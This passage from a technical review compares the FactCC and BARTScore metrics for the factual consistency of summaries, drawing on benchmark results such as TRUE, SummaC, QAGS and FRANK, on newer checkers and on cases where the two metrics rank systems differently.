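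FRANK contradicts itself on whether FactCC does worse on summaries from pre-trained systems. The text reports that FactCC and similar metrics did better on CNN/DM summaries from systems without pre-training, but a figure caption gives the pre-trained systems the highest correlation.

### Training on real errors

If the artificial training data misleads FactCC, better data should help. Chen and colleagues retrained FactCC on half of its original data, which they put at 100 million examples, a hundred times the published figure. They then added 34,912 examples with their own edits, sentences from reference summaries, or both.

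| Training data | Antonyms caught | Reference sentences accepted | Accuracy on the 503 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original data | 9.0% | 54.2% | 88.3% |
| With the new edits | 80.5% | 58.1% | 88.1% |
| With reference sentences | 4.9% | 78.1% | 88.7% |
| With both | 69.7% | 75.1% | 88.9% |

Adding the new edits fixed FactCC's weakness with antonyms, and adding the reference sentences fixed its tendency to reject rewording. But its accuracy on real summariser output hardly changed, staying close to the 88% that a program would get by accepting every claim. Either antonyms are rare among the mistakes summarisers make, or FactCC learned to detect only the antonym errors that scripted edits produce.

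Another approach is to generate the errors with a model. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) generated several paraphrases of each reference summary, kept the one that the paraphrasing model ranked tenth, and labelled any new information in it as an error. They expected these errors to resemble those of real summarisers more closely than swapped names do. The labels are the weak point, because a low-ranked paraphrase may be clumsy without being false.

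Gekhman and colleagues used summaries generated by real summarisation models. They trained T5 models of five sizes to summarise, ran them on CNN/DM articles, and had a 540-billion-parameter language model label each summary as consistent or inconsistent. Ten researchers checked 100 of the labels and found 89 correct.

They then trained identical 11-billion-parameter classifiers, each on 100,000 examples from one source of data. They compared these with a classifier trained on ANLI, a standard NLI dataset, and tried combining the two kinds of data. The table gives the average ROC AUC on human-labelled summaries.

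| Training data | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| FactCC's data | 81.2% | 65.1% |
| FactCC's data and ANLI | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| Labelled real summaries | 86.2% | 85.7% |
| Labelled real summaries and ANLI | 87.9% | 86.0% |

Training on the real summaries gave better results on both datasets, by about 21 points on XSum and 5 on the other. All the classifiers were the same size, so FactCC's small, old model can't be the only reason it does poorly on XSum.

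However, the XSum comparison favours the real summaries. Gekhman and colleagues had trained their summarisers on XSum, so the classifier had already seen summaries in that style, while FactCC's data offered nothing similar. They call it a test on an unfamiliar domain because none of the training articles came from XSum.

Better labels also account for part of the gain. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with the artificial data from *Falsesum*, combined with ANLI, which gave an average of 80.8% across the test sets. Relabelling the same examples with the large language model raised the average to 85.3%. Real summaries with labels made about as unreliable as Falsesum's gave 85.5%, and real summaries with good labels gave 86.4%. Either improvement alone therefore brought most of the benefit.

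FactCC's labels can be hard to defend. In one of its "inconsistent" examples, Los Angeles firefighters "worked Two on Tuesday" to rescue a fire engine from a sinkhole. Gekhman and colleagues identify the inserted error as the change from "firetruck" to "fire engine", but these mean the same thing. The script that inserted the error more likely swapped "several hours" for "Two", producing a garbled phrase that few modern summarisers would write.

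FactCC's data is still useful. Adding it to ANLI raised the result on CNN/DM by 3 points but lowered it by almost 4 on XSum. A smaller classifier scored 75.3% on CNN/DM with FactCC's data alone and 70.6% with ANLI. Laban and colleagues put the data to a narrower use. Their checker takes its judgments from an NLI model and uses 10,000 of FactCC's examples only to learn how to combine the scores for pairs of sentences. It averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy across six datasets, 5 points better than earlier methods.

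## How closely each metric follows human judgements

BARTScore agrees with human judgements more closely than FactCC does in most published tests. The gap varies with the version of BARTScore and the kind of text, and it is often small when the tests use only news summaries.

### Choosing between two sentences

The simplest test is Rank19, which Tobias Falke and colleagues published in 2019. It has 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and a metric succeeds on a pair if it scores the correct sentence higher. Yuan and colleagues report Rank19 results for FactCC, people and several versions of BARTScore. They also report Pearson correlations between those BARTScore versions and human judgements on QAGS, a set of 235 CNN/DM and 239 XSum summaries that Alex Wang and colleagues collected in 2020.

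| Metric | Rank19 accuracy | QAGS, CNN/DM | QAGS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 63.0% | 0.459 | 0.097 |
| FactCC | 70.0% | not reported | not reported |
| BARTScore | 68.4% | 0.661 | 0.009 |
| BARTScore-CNN | 83.6% | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| BARTScore-CNN-Para | 78.8% | 0.680 | 0.074 |
| BARTScore-CNN with prompts | 79.6% | 0.719 | 0.094 |
| People | 83.9% | | |

Plain BARTScore orders 255 of the Rank19 pairs correctly and FactCC orders 261, a difference that could easily be chance. Fine-tuning on CNN/DM raises BARTScore's total by 57 to 312, one fewer than people order correctly. BARTScore's lead over FactCC on this test therefore comes entirely from fine-tuning. The Rank19 sentences come from CNN/DM summaries, the same kind of text used to fine-tune BARTScore-CNN, but FactCC was also trained on similar text, since its training claims come from CNN/DM articles.

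Matching human accuracy on Rank19 is less impressive than it sounds. People disagreed with the labels on about 60 pairs, so some of the labels are probably debatable. The format also suits BARTScore, which is best at comparing sentences that share a source, as both sentences in each pair do. A one-sentence source also never exceeds its input limit. FactCC was trained to check claims against whole articles, so a single source sentence is unlike its training input.

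### The effect of each version

Fine-tuning on CNN/DM also improves BARTScore's correlation with human judgements on QAGS. The correlation reaches 0.735 on the CNN/DM summaries but is still poor on the XSum summaries, at 0.184. The scores therefore account for about 54% of the variation in the human judgements on CNN/DM and about 3% on XSum.

Further training on paraphrases undoes part of the gain. BARTScore-CNN then ranks 18 fewer pairs correctly on Rank19, and both of its QAGS correlations fall. Adding prompts to BARTScore-CNN reduces the number of correctly ranked pairs by 15 and also lowers both correlations.

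Paraphrase training does not always hurt. SummEval contains 1,600 CNN/DM summaries by 16 systems, which experts rated from 1 to 5 on qualities including consistency with the source. On its consistency ratings, the Spearman correlation is 0.311 for plain BARTScore, 0.382 for BARTScore-CNN and 0.401 for BARTScore-CNN-Para. Yuan and colleagues found BARTScore-CNN-Para significantly better than the other two. With prompts, the correlation is 0.378. BARTScore-CNN is still the best choice for faithfulness overall, but its advantage over the paraphrase-trained version is clear only on Rank19 and QAGS.

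### Correlation with human scores

Yuan and colleagues give no QAGS figures for FactCC, but *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares the two metrics directly on six sets of human scores, using BARTScore-CNN and a version of FactCC built on RoBERTa. The table shows Pearson correlations for individual summaries.

| Human scores | BARTScore-CNN | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS, CNN/DM | 0.73 | 0.40 |
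| FRANK, CNN/DM | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummEval | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| QAGS, XSum | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| FRANK, XSum | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Maynez and colleagues' XSum annotations | 0.25 | 0.04 |

BARTScore-CNN correlates with human judgements much better than FactCC on two of the three CNN/DM sets and about as well on the third. On XSum, neither metric's correlation exceeds 0.30. FactCC does better on the QAGS set, perhaps because BARTScore is scoring another BART model's summaries there. BARTScore does better on the other two XSum sets, whose summaries come from other systems.

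These correlations pool summaries from several systems, so they may partly reflect differences between systems. Pagnoni and colleagues corrected for this on FRANK by using partial correlations. For FactCC, the partial Pearson correlation is 0.36 on CNN/DM, 0.07 on XSum and 0.20 on both together. The first two are almost the same as the ordinary correlations of 0.38 and 0.06, although the two teams used different versions of FactCC. Differences between systems therefore seem to contribute little to FactCC's correlation within a single dataset.

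Some of BARTScore's 0.58 on FRANK could come from favouring copied text. In FRANK's CNN/DM data, the pointer-generator network makes factual errors in 26% of its summaries, while an older system that cannot copy makes them in 74%. BARTScore could therefore separate these two systems without detecting any errors. Pagnoni and colleagues did not test BARTScore, so their study doesn't show how much of the 0.58 comes from this effect.

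FactCC's partial Spearman correlation on XSum is 0.25, much higher than its Pearson correlation of 0.07, but the Pearson figure is safer to use because the rank-based figures on XSum are erratic. For example, a simple baseline that compares extracted facts has a Pearson correlation of 0.00 and a Spearman correlation of −0.45 on the same summaries. A likely cause is the adjustment for differences between systems, which subtracts each system's average score. Most XSum summaries have a human score of 0, and the subtraction turns these identical scores into different ones depending on the system. Ranking them then brings back the differences between systems that the adjustment was supposed to remove.

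Some researchers reject the adjustment altogether. Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, argue that a metric's input is only the text, not the system's identity. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a system's habits, such as copying or garbled grammar, are visible in the text. They do report results for CNN/DM and XSum separately, which removes the largest source of confounding.

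The paper's own metric, HaRiM+, starts from BARTScore and subtracts a penalty for tokens to which BART assigns nearly the same probability with an empty source as with the real one. For a token with probability $p$ given the source and $q$ without it, the penalty is $(1-p)(1-(p-q))$. In the earlier maple leaves example, "green" has a probability of 0.30 either way, so its penalty is 0.70. "Maple" has 0.40 with the source and 0.02 without, so its penalty is 0.37. On FRANK's CNN/DM summaries, HaRiM+ followed the human scores significantly better than every other metric tested, including both fine-tuned versions of BARTScore. This supports the view that BARTScore loses accuracy by giving high scores to text that would be probable whatever the source contained.

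### The TRUE benchmark

The broadest comparison of the two metrics is *TRUE*, which covers 11 datasets and labels each text as either consistent or inconsistent. Five datasets contain news summaries, and three contain replies from dialogue systems that were supposed to rely on a given passage. PAWS contains pairs of similar sentences that may or may not be paraphrases, and FEVER and VitaminC contain claims to check against Wikipedia. The table gives the ROC AUC of each metric.

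| Dataset | Kind of text | Consistent texts | BARTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Summaries, both datasets | 33.2% | **86.1%** | 76.4% |
| SummEval | Summaries, CNN/DM | 81.6% | 73.5% | **75.9%** |
| MNBM | Summaries, XSum | 10.2% | **60.9%** | 59.4% |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | Summaries | 48.1% | **80.9%** | 76.4% |
| QAGS-XSum | Summaries | 48.5% | 53.8% | **64.9%** |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 33.7% | **86.3%** | 64.4% |
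| Q² | Dialogue | 57.7% | **64.9%** | 63.7% |
| DialFact | Dialogue | 38.5% | **65.6%** | 55.3% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 44.2% | **77.5%** | 64.0% |
| FEVER | Fact-checking | 35.1% | **64.1%** | 61.9% |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 49.9% | **63.2%** | 56.3% |
| Average without FEVER and VitaminC | | | **72.2%** | 66.7% |

(MNBM is the set of XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues. The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because another metric in the study had trained on them.)

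BARTScore outperforms FactCC on nine of the 11 datasets and by 5.5 points on average, but hardly any of that lead comes from summaries. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) groups the same results by task. On the five summary datasets, BARTScore averages 71.0% and FactCC 70.6%. On dialogue the averages are 72.3% and 61.1%, and on PAWS they are 77.5% and 64.0%. FactCC was designed for news summaries, so its weaker results elsewhere are not surprising.

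BARTScore's two largest leads are also weak evidence that it measures factual accuracy. On BEGIN, where it leads by 22 points, counting the words the reply shares with the passage scores 86.4%, slightly above BARTScore, because faithful replies share far more words with the passage than unfaithful ones do. On PAWS, ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account as well as shared words, reaches 82.2% and beats BARTScore by almost five points. Counting shared words alone does no better than guessing there, because the two sentences in a pair use nearly the same words whether or not they mean the same thing.

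*TRUE* used a version of BARTScore with paraphrase training, the kind that did worse than BARTScore-CNN on Rank19 and QAGS. Its results for summaries may therefore understate what BARTScore can do, while its result on PAWS may benefit from that training. The choice of version probably doesn't explain both of FactCC's wins. Fabbri and colleagues used BARTScore-CNN, and FactCC still scored higher on the XSum part of QAGS and level with it on SummEval.

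BARTScore's 53.8% on QAGS-XSum is barely better than guessing. With 239 summaries, the margin of error is roughly seven points either way, so BARTScore may be no better than chance on this dataset. FactCC's 64.9% is clearly above chance but still too low to be of much use for filtering summaries.

On FRANK, a metric could score above 75% just by telling XSum summaries from CNN/DM ones. FactCC's 76.4% is close to that level. BARTScore's 86.1% is well above it, so BARTScore must be responding to more than the dataset difference, though that could include differences between summarization systems.

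Article length may also weaken FactCC's results on FRANK. The articles there average 548 words, which exceeds FactCC's 512-token limit, while those in SummEval and QAGS-XSum average about 350. But BARTScore also outperforms FactCC on QAGS-CNN/DM, where the articles are even shorter, so length can't fully explain the difference.

Five of the datasets have a separate test portion, and BARTScore also leads on all five test portions, by 7 to 19 points. Only one of the five, FRANK, contains summaries.

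Errors in the labels limit how high any metric can score. *TRUE* reports wrong labels in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples, and in 35 of 80 examples on which its three best metrics all failed. A strong metric may therefore be better than its score suggests. Label errors matter less for BARTScore and FactCC, which make far more mistakes than wrong labels can explain.

### Results with a cut-off

ROC AUC measures how well a metric ranks summaries, but filtering them requires a cut-off. The SummaC benchmark, by Laban and colleagues, tests this pass-or-fail classification on six datasets. It sets a separate cut-off for each dataset using one portion of the data and measures balanced accuracy on another. Laban and colleagues tested FactCC but not BARTScore. Fabbri and colleagues later ran both on the benchmark.

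| Dataset | FactCC (Laban and colleagues) | FactCC (Fabbri and colleagues) | BARTScore-CNN (Fabbri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.1% | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| XSumFaith | 57.6% | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Polytope | 61.0% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| FactCC's own test set | 75.9% | 77.1% | 66.8% |
| SummEval | 60.1% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| FRANK | 59.4% | 70.3% | 80.0% |
| Average | 62.8% | 70.4% | 68.9% |

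FactCC scores 1.5 points higher than BARTScore in the direct comparison, whereas *TRUE* ranks BARTScore higher. FactCC's lead depends on its own test set, whose claims resemble those it was designed to check. Without that set, the two are effectively tied, with BARTScore-CNN averaging 69.4% and FactCC 69.1%.

The two results for FactCC differ by almost eight points on average, partly because the labels on Polytope changed. Laban and colleagues had counted omissions and additions as inconsistencies, but Fabbri and colleagues found that most of these summaries copied the source and were faithful, so they relabelled them. After the change, SummaC-ZS, the simpler of the two checkers that Laban and colleagues built, rose from 62.0% to 81.5% on Polytope, about as much as FactCC did.

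*TRUE* reports higher ROC AUC for FactCC than Laban and colleagues do, with 75.9% against 61.4% on SummEval and 73.9% against 62.7% on FRANK's test portion. Relabelling can't explain these gaps, because SummaC-ZS scored nearly the same on these datasets in both papers. The more likely cause is how each team ran FactCC. Laban and colleagues may have entered each summary as a single claim, which suits FactCC badly. The average of 62.8% therefore probably understates how FactCC performs when users run it well.

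Results on CoGenSumm show how much harder it is to apply a cut-off than to choose between two summaries. Like Rank19, CoGenSumm comes from Falke and colleagues and contains correct and incorrect summaries from CNN/DM systems. BARTScore-CNN orders 83.6% of the Rank19 pairs correctly, but its balanced accuracy on CoGenSumm is only 63.3%. FactCC drops much less, from 70.0% to about 64%. The comparison isn't exact, because CoGenSumm uses whole articles as sources. Still, a larger drop is expected for BARTScore, because its scores vary between articles even when the summaries are equally faithful.

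On SummEval, which metric does better depends on the measure. FactCC has the higher ROC AUC in *TRUE* and the higher balanced accuracy in the test by Fabbri and colleagues. But BARTScore has the higher plain accuracy, 68.9% to 65.3%, when *TRUE* sets a cut-off for each metric. Their correlations with human judgements are equal. These differences are too small to justify preferring either metric.

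All the figures that depend on a cut-off are somewhat optimistic, because each metric's cut-off was set using labelled examples from the same dataset. A user with a new kind of text has no such examples, which is a bigger problem for BARTScore than for FactCC.

In Laban and colleagues' test on one graphics card, FactCC processed 13,900 documents per minute, compared with about 430 for their own checkers and 23 for QuestEval, which generates and answers questions.

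### Long documents

BARTScore depends most on fine-tuning when the documents are long. Koh and colleagues had three annotators judge 204 summaries of scientific papers and 204 of US government reports. They trained their long-input version of FactCC separately for each kind of document, as with the fine-tuned BARTScore.

| Metric | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BARTScore | 0.25 | 0.17 |
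| BARTScore fine-tuned on the same kind of document | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| FactCC | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| SummaC | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The figures are Pearson correlations with human consistency scores. Plain BARTScore and FactCC have similar correlations on scientific papers. FactCC appears to do better on government reports, but this is uncertain because plain BARTScore's correlation there is 0.17 in one table and 0.23 in another. Fine-tuning on government reports raises BARTScore's correlation well above FactCC's. Fine-tuning on a different kind of document is much less effective, and BARTScore fine-tuned on scientific papers reaches only 0.19 on the reports.

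FactCC correlates positively with human judgements here, whereas Bishop and colleagues found slightly negative correlations on scientific papers. The extended input and the retraining are likely reasons for the difference.

The two metrics also detect different errors. Koh and colleagues found that BARTScore was better than FactCC at detecting wrong links between sentences. They attribute this to BARTScore reading the whole summary at once. Combining metrics can therefore help. Averaging the fine-tuned BARTScore with SummaC, which is better at detecting wrong names and additions, raised the correlation to 0.38 on the papers and 0.59 on the reports.

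### Newer checkers

Both metrics now trail newer checkers by a wide margin. The table compares average ROC AUC on the nine *TRUE* datasets.

| Checker | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 110 million | 66.7% |
| BARTScore | about 400 million | 72.2% |
| T5 trained on ANLI | 11 billion | 81.5% |
| WeCheck | 435 million | 84.8% |

WeCheck is about the same size as BARTScore and scores 12.6 points higher, so size can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues trained it on summaries and dialogue replies generated by real systems. They labelled each text by combining the outputs of three existing checkers, using a statistical model that estimated how reliable each checker was. Like Gekhman and colleagues, they replaced FactCC's scripted errors with real ones. The comparison favours WeCheck somewhat, because its training data includes examples from PAWS and summaries by BART models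 trained on CNN/DM and XSum, the two sources of all the summaries in *TRUE*.

AlignScore, which Yuheng Zha and colleagues published in 2023, is closer to FactCC in design. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it as a RoBERTa classifier trained on data from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrasing and fact verification. Its training examples are therefore far more varied than FactCC's. To score a summary, it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages these. This removes FactCC's input limit but has the same risk of leniency as Marinov's method of splitting the evidence.

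In the 2025 stress test by Mujahid and colleagues, MiniCheck, another small classifier, was far more stable than BARTScore under rewording. Stability alone doesn't show that a metric agrees with human judgements, since a checker that gave every summary the same score would be perfectly stable.

Large language models can also be prompted to rate a summary's consistency with its source. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares seven of them with human ratings on SummEval. Their Pearson correlations for consistency range from 0.55 for GPT-4o mini to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. BARTScore-CNN and FactCC both had 0.37 on SummEval, though the set-ups may differ in which summaries they included and how they combined the ratings.

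However, not every language model beats the best older specialised checkers. Fabbri and colleagues' QAFactEval generates questions from the summary, answers them from the source and compares the answers. It had a correlation of 0.61 on SummEval, the same as GPT-4o in the 2026 comparison.

Language models can also use a rating scale differently from people, which lowers Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. Alpha was 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.12 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o ranked summaries much as people did but gave them quite different ratings. Anyone using GPT-4o as a filter would need to use human labels to set a cut-off, as with BARTScore.

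Stronger models do better on simple yes-or-no decisions. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, measures how often model judges agree with human labels on whether individual facts are consistent. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 91% of the time, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.79. The human annotators agreed with their own majority about 92% of the time. *DocScope* describes the task as largely saturated for the strongest judges.

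By comparison, FactCCX has a kappa of about 0.42, calculated from the counts in its test on 503 claims. This is a little over half the judges' figure, but the two tests use different texts, so the gap is only approximate.

Most of the human-labelled summaries used in these comparisons come from old systems, so the results probably overstate how closely BARTScore and FactCC follow human judgements of newer summaries. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) tested five other checkers, including SummaC and QAFactEval, on summaries grouped by the age of the system. Their balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower on average for the newest group than for the oldest. FactCC's accuracy is likely to fall similarly, because the scripted errors it was trained on resemble the mistakes of older systems.

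## When the two metrics rank systems differently

BARTScore and FactCC can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. An invented example uses the BARTScore values of the three twenty-token summaries discussed earlier, which were −0.69 for close wording, −0.89 for close wording with one wrong name, and −1.06 for a faithful paraphrase. System A writes ten faithful paraphrases. System B copies the article's wording but gets a name wrong in three of its ten summaries.

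| | Faithful summaries | Mean BARTScore | Summaries that pass FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 of 10 | −1.06 | 9 of 10 |
| System B | 7 of 10 | −0.75 | 7 of 10 |

BARTScore ranks B higher and FactCC ranks A higher. FactCC's ranking is correct, since A makes no errors. Even if B got a name wrong in every summary, its average BARTScore would be −0.89, still higher than A's.

FactCC ranks the two systems correctly only because the example assumes that it accepts nine of A's ten paraphrases and catches all three wrong names, and either assumption could be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that FactCC accepted only 41% of human-written reference sentences. At that rate, about four of A's summaries would pass, and both metrics would wrongly rank B first. If FactCC instead had the same error rates on B's summaries as in its 503-claim test, an average of 7.7 of them would pass, and it would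 rank A first only if it accepted more than 77% of A's paraphrases.

### Four models on Reddit posts and news

Real disagreements of this kind appear in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026), which tested a new training method on four models: BART, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion). The models summarised XSum articles and posts from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts that average 313 words and have one-sentence summaries.

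The table shows the models before the new training. BART and GPT-J had already been fine-tuned on each dataset's reference summaries, while LLaMA and DeepSeek received only a prompt asking for a one-sentence summary.

| Model | BARTScore, TL;DR | FactCC, TL;DR | AlignScore, TL;DR | BARTScore, XSum | FactCC, XSum | AlignScore, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | −3.48 | 43.2 | 84.9 | −3.69 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
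| GPT-J | −3.69 | 30.9 | 89.6 | −3.63 | 62.4 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek | −3.79 | 66.7 | 89.1 | −3.34 | 75.9 | 82.5 |
| LLaMA | −3.81 | 73.7 | 91.4 | −3.48 | 75.1 | 86.1 |

On TL;DR, BARTScore ranks the models, from best to worst, as BART, GPT-J, DeepSeek and LLaMA, while FactCC ranks them as LLaMA, DeepSeek, BART and GPT-J. Both metrics rank BART above GPT-J, but they reverse the other five pairs. On XSum, they differ only in the order of BART and GPT-J.

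The reversal between LLaMA and DeepSeek, one of five on TL;DR, means little because their BARTScores differ by only 0.02. In the other four, the systems differ by at least 0.10 on BARTScore and 23 points on FactCC. The test set has 6,553 posts, so chance could explain only a point or two of the FactCC gaps.

AlignScore, the newer classifier, agrees with FactCC on four of the five reversed pairs on TL;DR and on the reversed pair on XSum. The exception is GPT-J and DeepSeek, which AlignScore separates by only half a point. This agreement is some support for FactCC, but both are classifiers trained on labelled pairs of texts, so they could make the same mistakes. AlignScore also sometimes disagrees with both metrics. For example, it ranks GPT-J above BART on TL;DR. Ye and colleagues collected no human ratings of faithfulness, so their results can't show which order is right.

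They also present BARTScore, along with ROUGE-L, as a measure of coherence rather than faithfulness, and use FactCC and AlignScore for factuality. On that reading, LLaMA's summaries of Reddit posts are more faithful but less coherent than BART's, and the metrics don't contradict each other. Their choice of metrics follows *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024), which instead counts BARTScore as a measure of relevance to the source.

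### Whether training helped

BARTScore and FactCC also sometimes disagree about whether training improved a model. Ye and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write the summaries that people prefer.
- Model-based preference optimisation (MPO), which Choi and colleagues introduced, uses no human feedback. It trains a model to prefer its own beam-search summary, which it finds by keeping the most probable partial texts at each step, over a summary with randomly sampled words.
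- The new method scores two similar summaries with two automatic checkers and trains only on pairs where the checkers agree. The checkers disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs.

The results allow 19 comparisons between a trained model and its starting point. BARTScore and FactCC move in the same direction in 15 of them. These are the other four:

| Model and dataset | Training | BARTScore | FactCC | AlignScore |
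|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, XSum | MPO | −3.63 to −3.90 | 62.4 to 73.8 | 59.7 to 53.5 |
| DeepSeek, XSum | MPO | −3.34 to −3.39 | 75.9 to 78.8 | 82.5 to 81.3 |
| LLaMA, XSum | MPO | −3.48 to −3.49 | 75.1 to 76.0 | 86.1 to 79.8 |
| LLaMA, TL;DR | RLHF | −3.81 to −3.78 | 73.7 to 64.1 | 91.4 to 90.2 |

AlignScore falls in all four cases, so it agrees with BARTScore about the three MPO models and with FactCC about the RLHF model. Since it mostly agreed with FactCC in comparisons between models, it doesn't consistently support either metric.

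The metrics disagree most clearly for GPT-J on XSum, which may be due to how Ye and colleagues ran MPO. They gave MPO pairs of similar summaries, without the randomly sampled ones it was designed for. Both teams found that MPO can damage a model when the two summaries are alike. In one such run, BART's AlignScore on XSum fell from 61.9 to 36.3. If GPT-J's writing became clumsy, BARTScore would fall, but FactCC might not, because its training data includes claims with repeated and missing words that are still labeled "consistent".

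That explanation is a conjecture, but a separate test gives it some indirect support. When GPT-4o mini compared the models' summaries for overall quality, it preferred the new method's GPT-J summaries to the MPO version's 80% of the time, but to the original model's only 44% of the time. MPO therefore probably made GPT-J's summaries worse overall. But the comparison also covered informativeness, coherence and readability, so it doesn't show whether the summaries became less faithful.

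The new method raised both BARTScore and FactCC in all eight comparisons. The rise in FactCC is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the two checkers used to label the training data was a version of SummaC trained on FactCC's artificial examples. The method also made summaries less detailed, according to GPT-4o mini's explanations for its choices. Fewer details leave less room for error, so part of the gain may come from omitting them.

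### The same model in two papers

The way a team runs BARTScore and FactCC can change the result as much as the choice between them. Choi et al. and Ye et al. both tested the same public RLHF version of GPT-J on TL;DR, using beam search. The table shows how each metric's score changes between the fine-tuned model and the RLHF version.

| Metric | Choi and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
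| BARTScore | −1.25 to −1.35 | −3.69 to −3.59 |
| FactCC | 64.2 to 54.4 | 30.9 to 34.1 |
| AlignScore | 89.2 to 83.1 | 89.6 to 81.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 26.7 to 23.6 | 26.8 to 23.4 |

AlignScore and ROUGE-L scores are nearly the same in the two papers, so the summaries were probably similar. BARTScore and FactCC scores differ greatly between the papers. On both metrics, RLHF made GPT-J worse in the 2024 paper and better in the 2026 paper. The two metrics agree with each other within each paper even though the papers' results conflict, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

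The BARTScore gap could come from a different checkpoint or scoring direction. It is more than ten times the 0.17 difference between two checkpoints in the documentation's example. The formula in the 2026 paper shows the usual source-to-summary direction, but the paper doesn't name the checkpoint. Neither paper explains the FactCC gap. Another team's set-up might therefore give different results for the five reversed pairs on TL;DR.

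When Herserant and Guigue (2025) tried to reproduce published SummEval results in *AllSummedUp*, BARTScore's Spearman correlation with human consistency ratings was 0.24, which is 0.14 below the published figure. They name different software versions as one possible cause of such gaps. They didn't rerun FactCC.

### How far the metrics agree on single summaries

On XSum, the two metrics hardly agree about individual summaries either, though their system averages could differ even if they mostly agreed. In *X-FACTOR*, Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) had the summariser PEGASUS write ten summaries of each article, with varying amounts of randomness. For each metric, they kept the highest-scoring summary of each article and correlated that metric's scores for those summaries with the scores from other metrics.

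The correlation between BARTScore and FactCC was 0.086 for summaries selected using BARTScore and 0.036 for those selected using FactCC. Neither differs significantly from zero. Both metrics correlated more strongly with two other checkers. BARTScore's correlation was 0.32 with SummaC and 0.40 with FactGraph, which compares graphs of the texts' meaning as well as the texts themselves. FactCC's correlations were 0.17 with SummaC and 0.29 with FactGraph.

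The method probably understates the agreement between BARTScore and FactCC, because keeping only the best of ten summaries narrows the range of scores. The sample was also small, roughly 240 articles judging by which correlations reached significance, so a true correlation of about 0.2 is possible. Even that would be weak for two metrics meant to measure the same property.

Chaudhury and colleagues also tested how selecting summaries with one metric affects scores on the other. They report BARTScore on a positive scale, where higher is better.

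| PEGASUS on XSum | BARTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 6.3 | 32.6 |
| Best of ten by BARTScore | 7.6 | 32.2 |
| Best of ten by FactCC | 6.3 | 45.1 |
| Trained only on examples that FactCC rates highly | 7.5 | 44.5 |

Choosing summaries by one metric barely changes their scores on the other, but filtering the training data with FactCC raises both scores. One possible reason is that the filter keeps reference summaries whose wording is close to the article's, so the model learns to copy more. The paper doesn't measure copying, however.

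The same paper contains another system-level reversal, among five summarisers that served as baselines. FASUM ranks first on FactCC and last on BARTScore, and the two metrics disagree on the order of six of the ten pairs. Here two other checkers, FactGraph and a model trained on the inference dataset ANLI, order the five systems exactly as BARTScore does. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, which introduced FASUM, measured the system's faithfulness with its own version of FactCC, so someone who read only that score could easily overrate FASUM.

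FactCC can also rank systems differently from newer metrics. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, had models write several summaries of each article and compared three procedures for choosing the best sentences from them. When BART wrote the summaries, one procedure scored highest on FactCC, while another scored highest on MiniCheck, AlignScore and FactKB. BARTScore isn't among the paper's five faithfulness metrics.

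Measures of this kind often agree only weakly. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found little or no correlation between most of the hallucination metrics they tested. Their results are only indirect evidence here, because they tested neither BARTScore nor FactCC and studied dialogue and question answering, not summarisation. Overlap between metrics can also be misleading. On some of their dialogue data, two metrics shared over 80% of their correct predictions, but only because both labelled every reply a hallucination.

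### Which explanations fit

Differences in how much the systems copy from their sources may explain the reversals. Durmus and colleagues found that FactCC's scores on CNN/DM summaries correlated more strongly with density, a measure of copying (0.59), than with human ratings of faithfulness (0.36).

Durmus and colleagues then trained a classifier to judge faithfulness while discouraging it from encoding density. Among systems that were both abstractive and faithful, it ranked 59% of the pairs correctly, compared with 38% for FactCC and 28% for a version of FactCC built on Electra, the new classifier's underlying model. This is good evidence that reliance on copying causes some of FactCC's ranking mistakes. They didn't test BARTScore, but inserting source sentences raised its scores in the experiments by Mujahid and colleagues.

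But if both metrics give higher scores to copied text, copying should usually make them agree on which system is better. It can make them rank two systems differently only when it affects one metric much more strongly, or when the system that copies more also makes more errors, as in the invented case. Ye and colleagues don't report how much each model copied, so we can't test this with their results.

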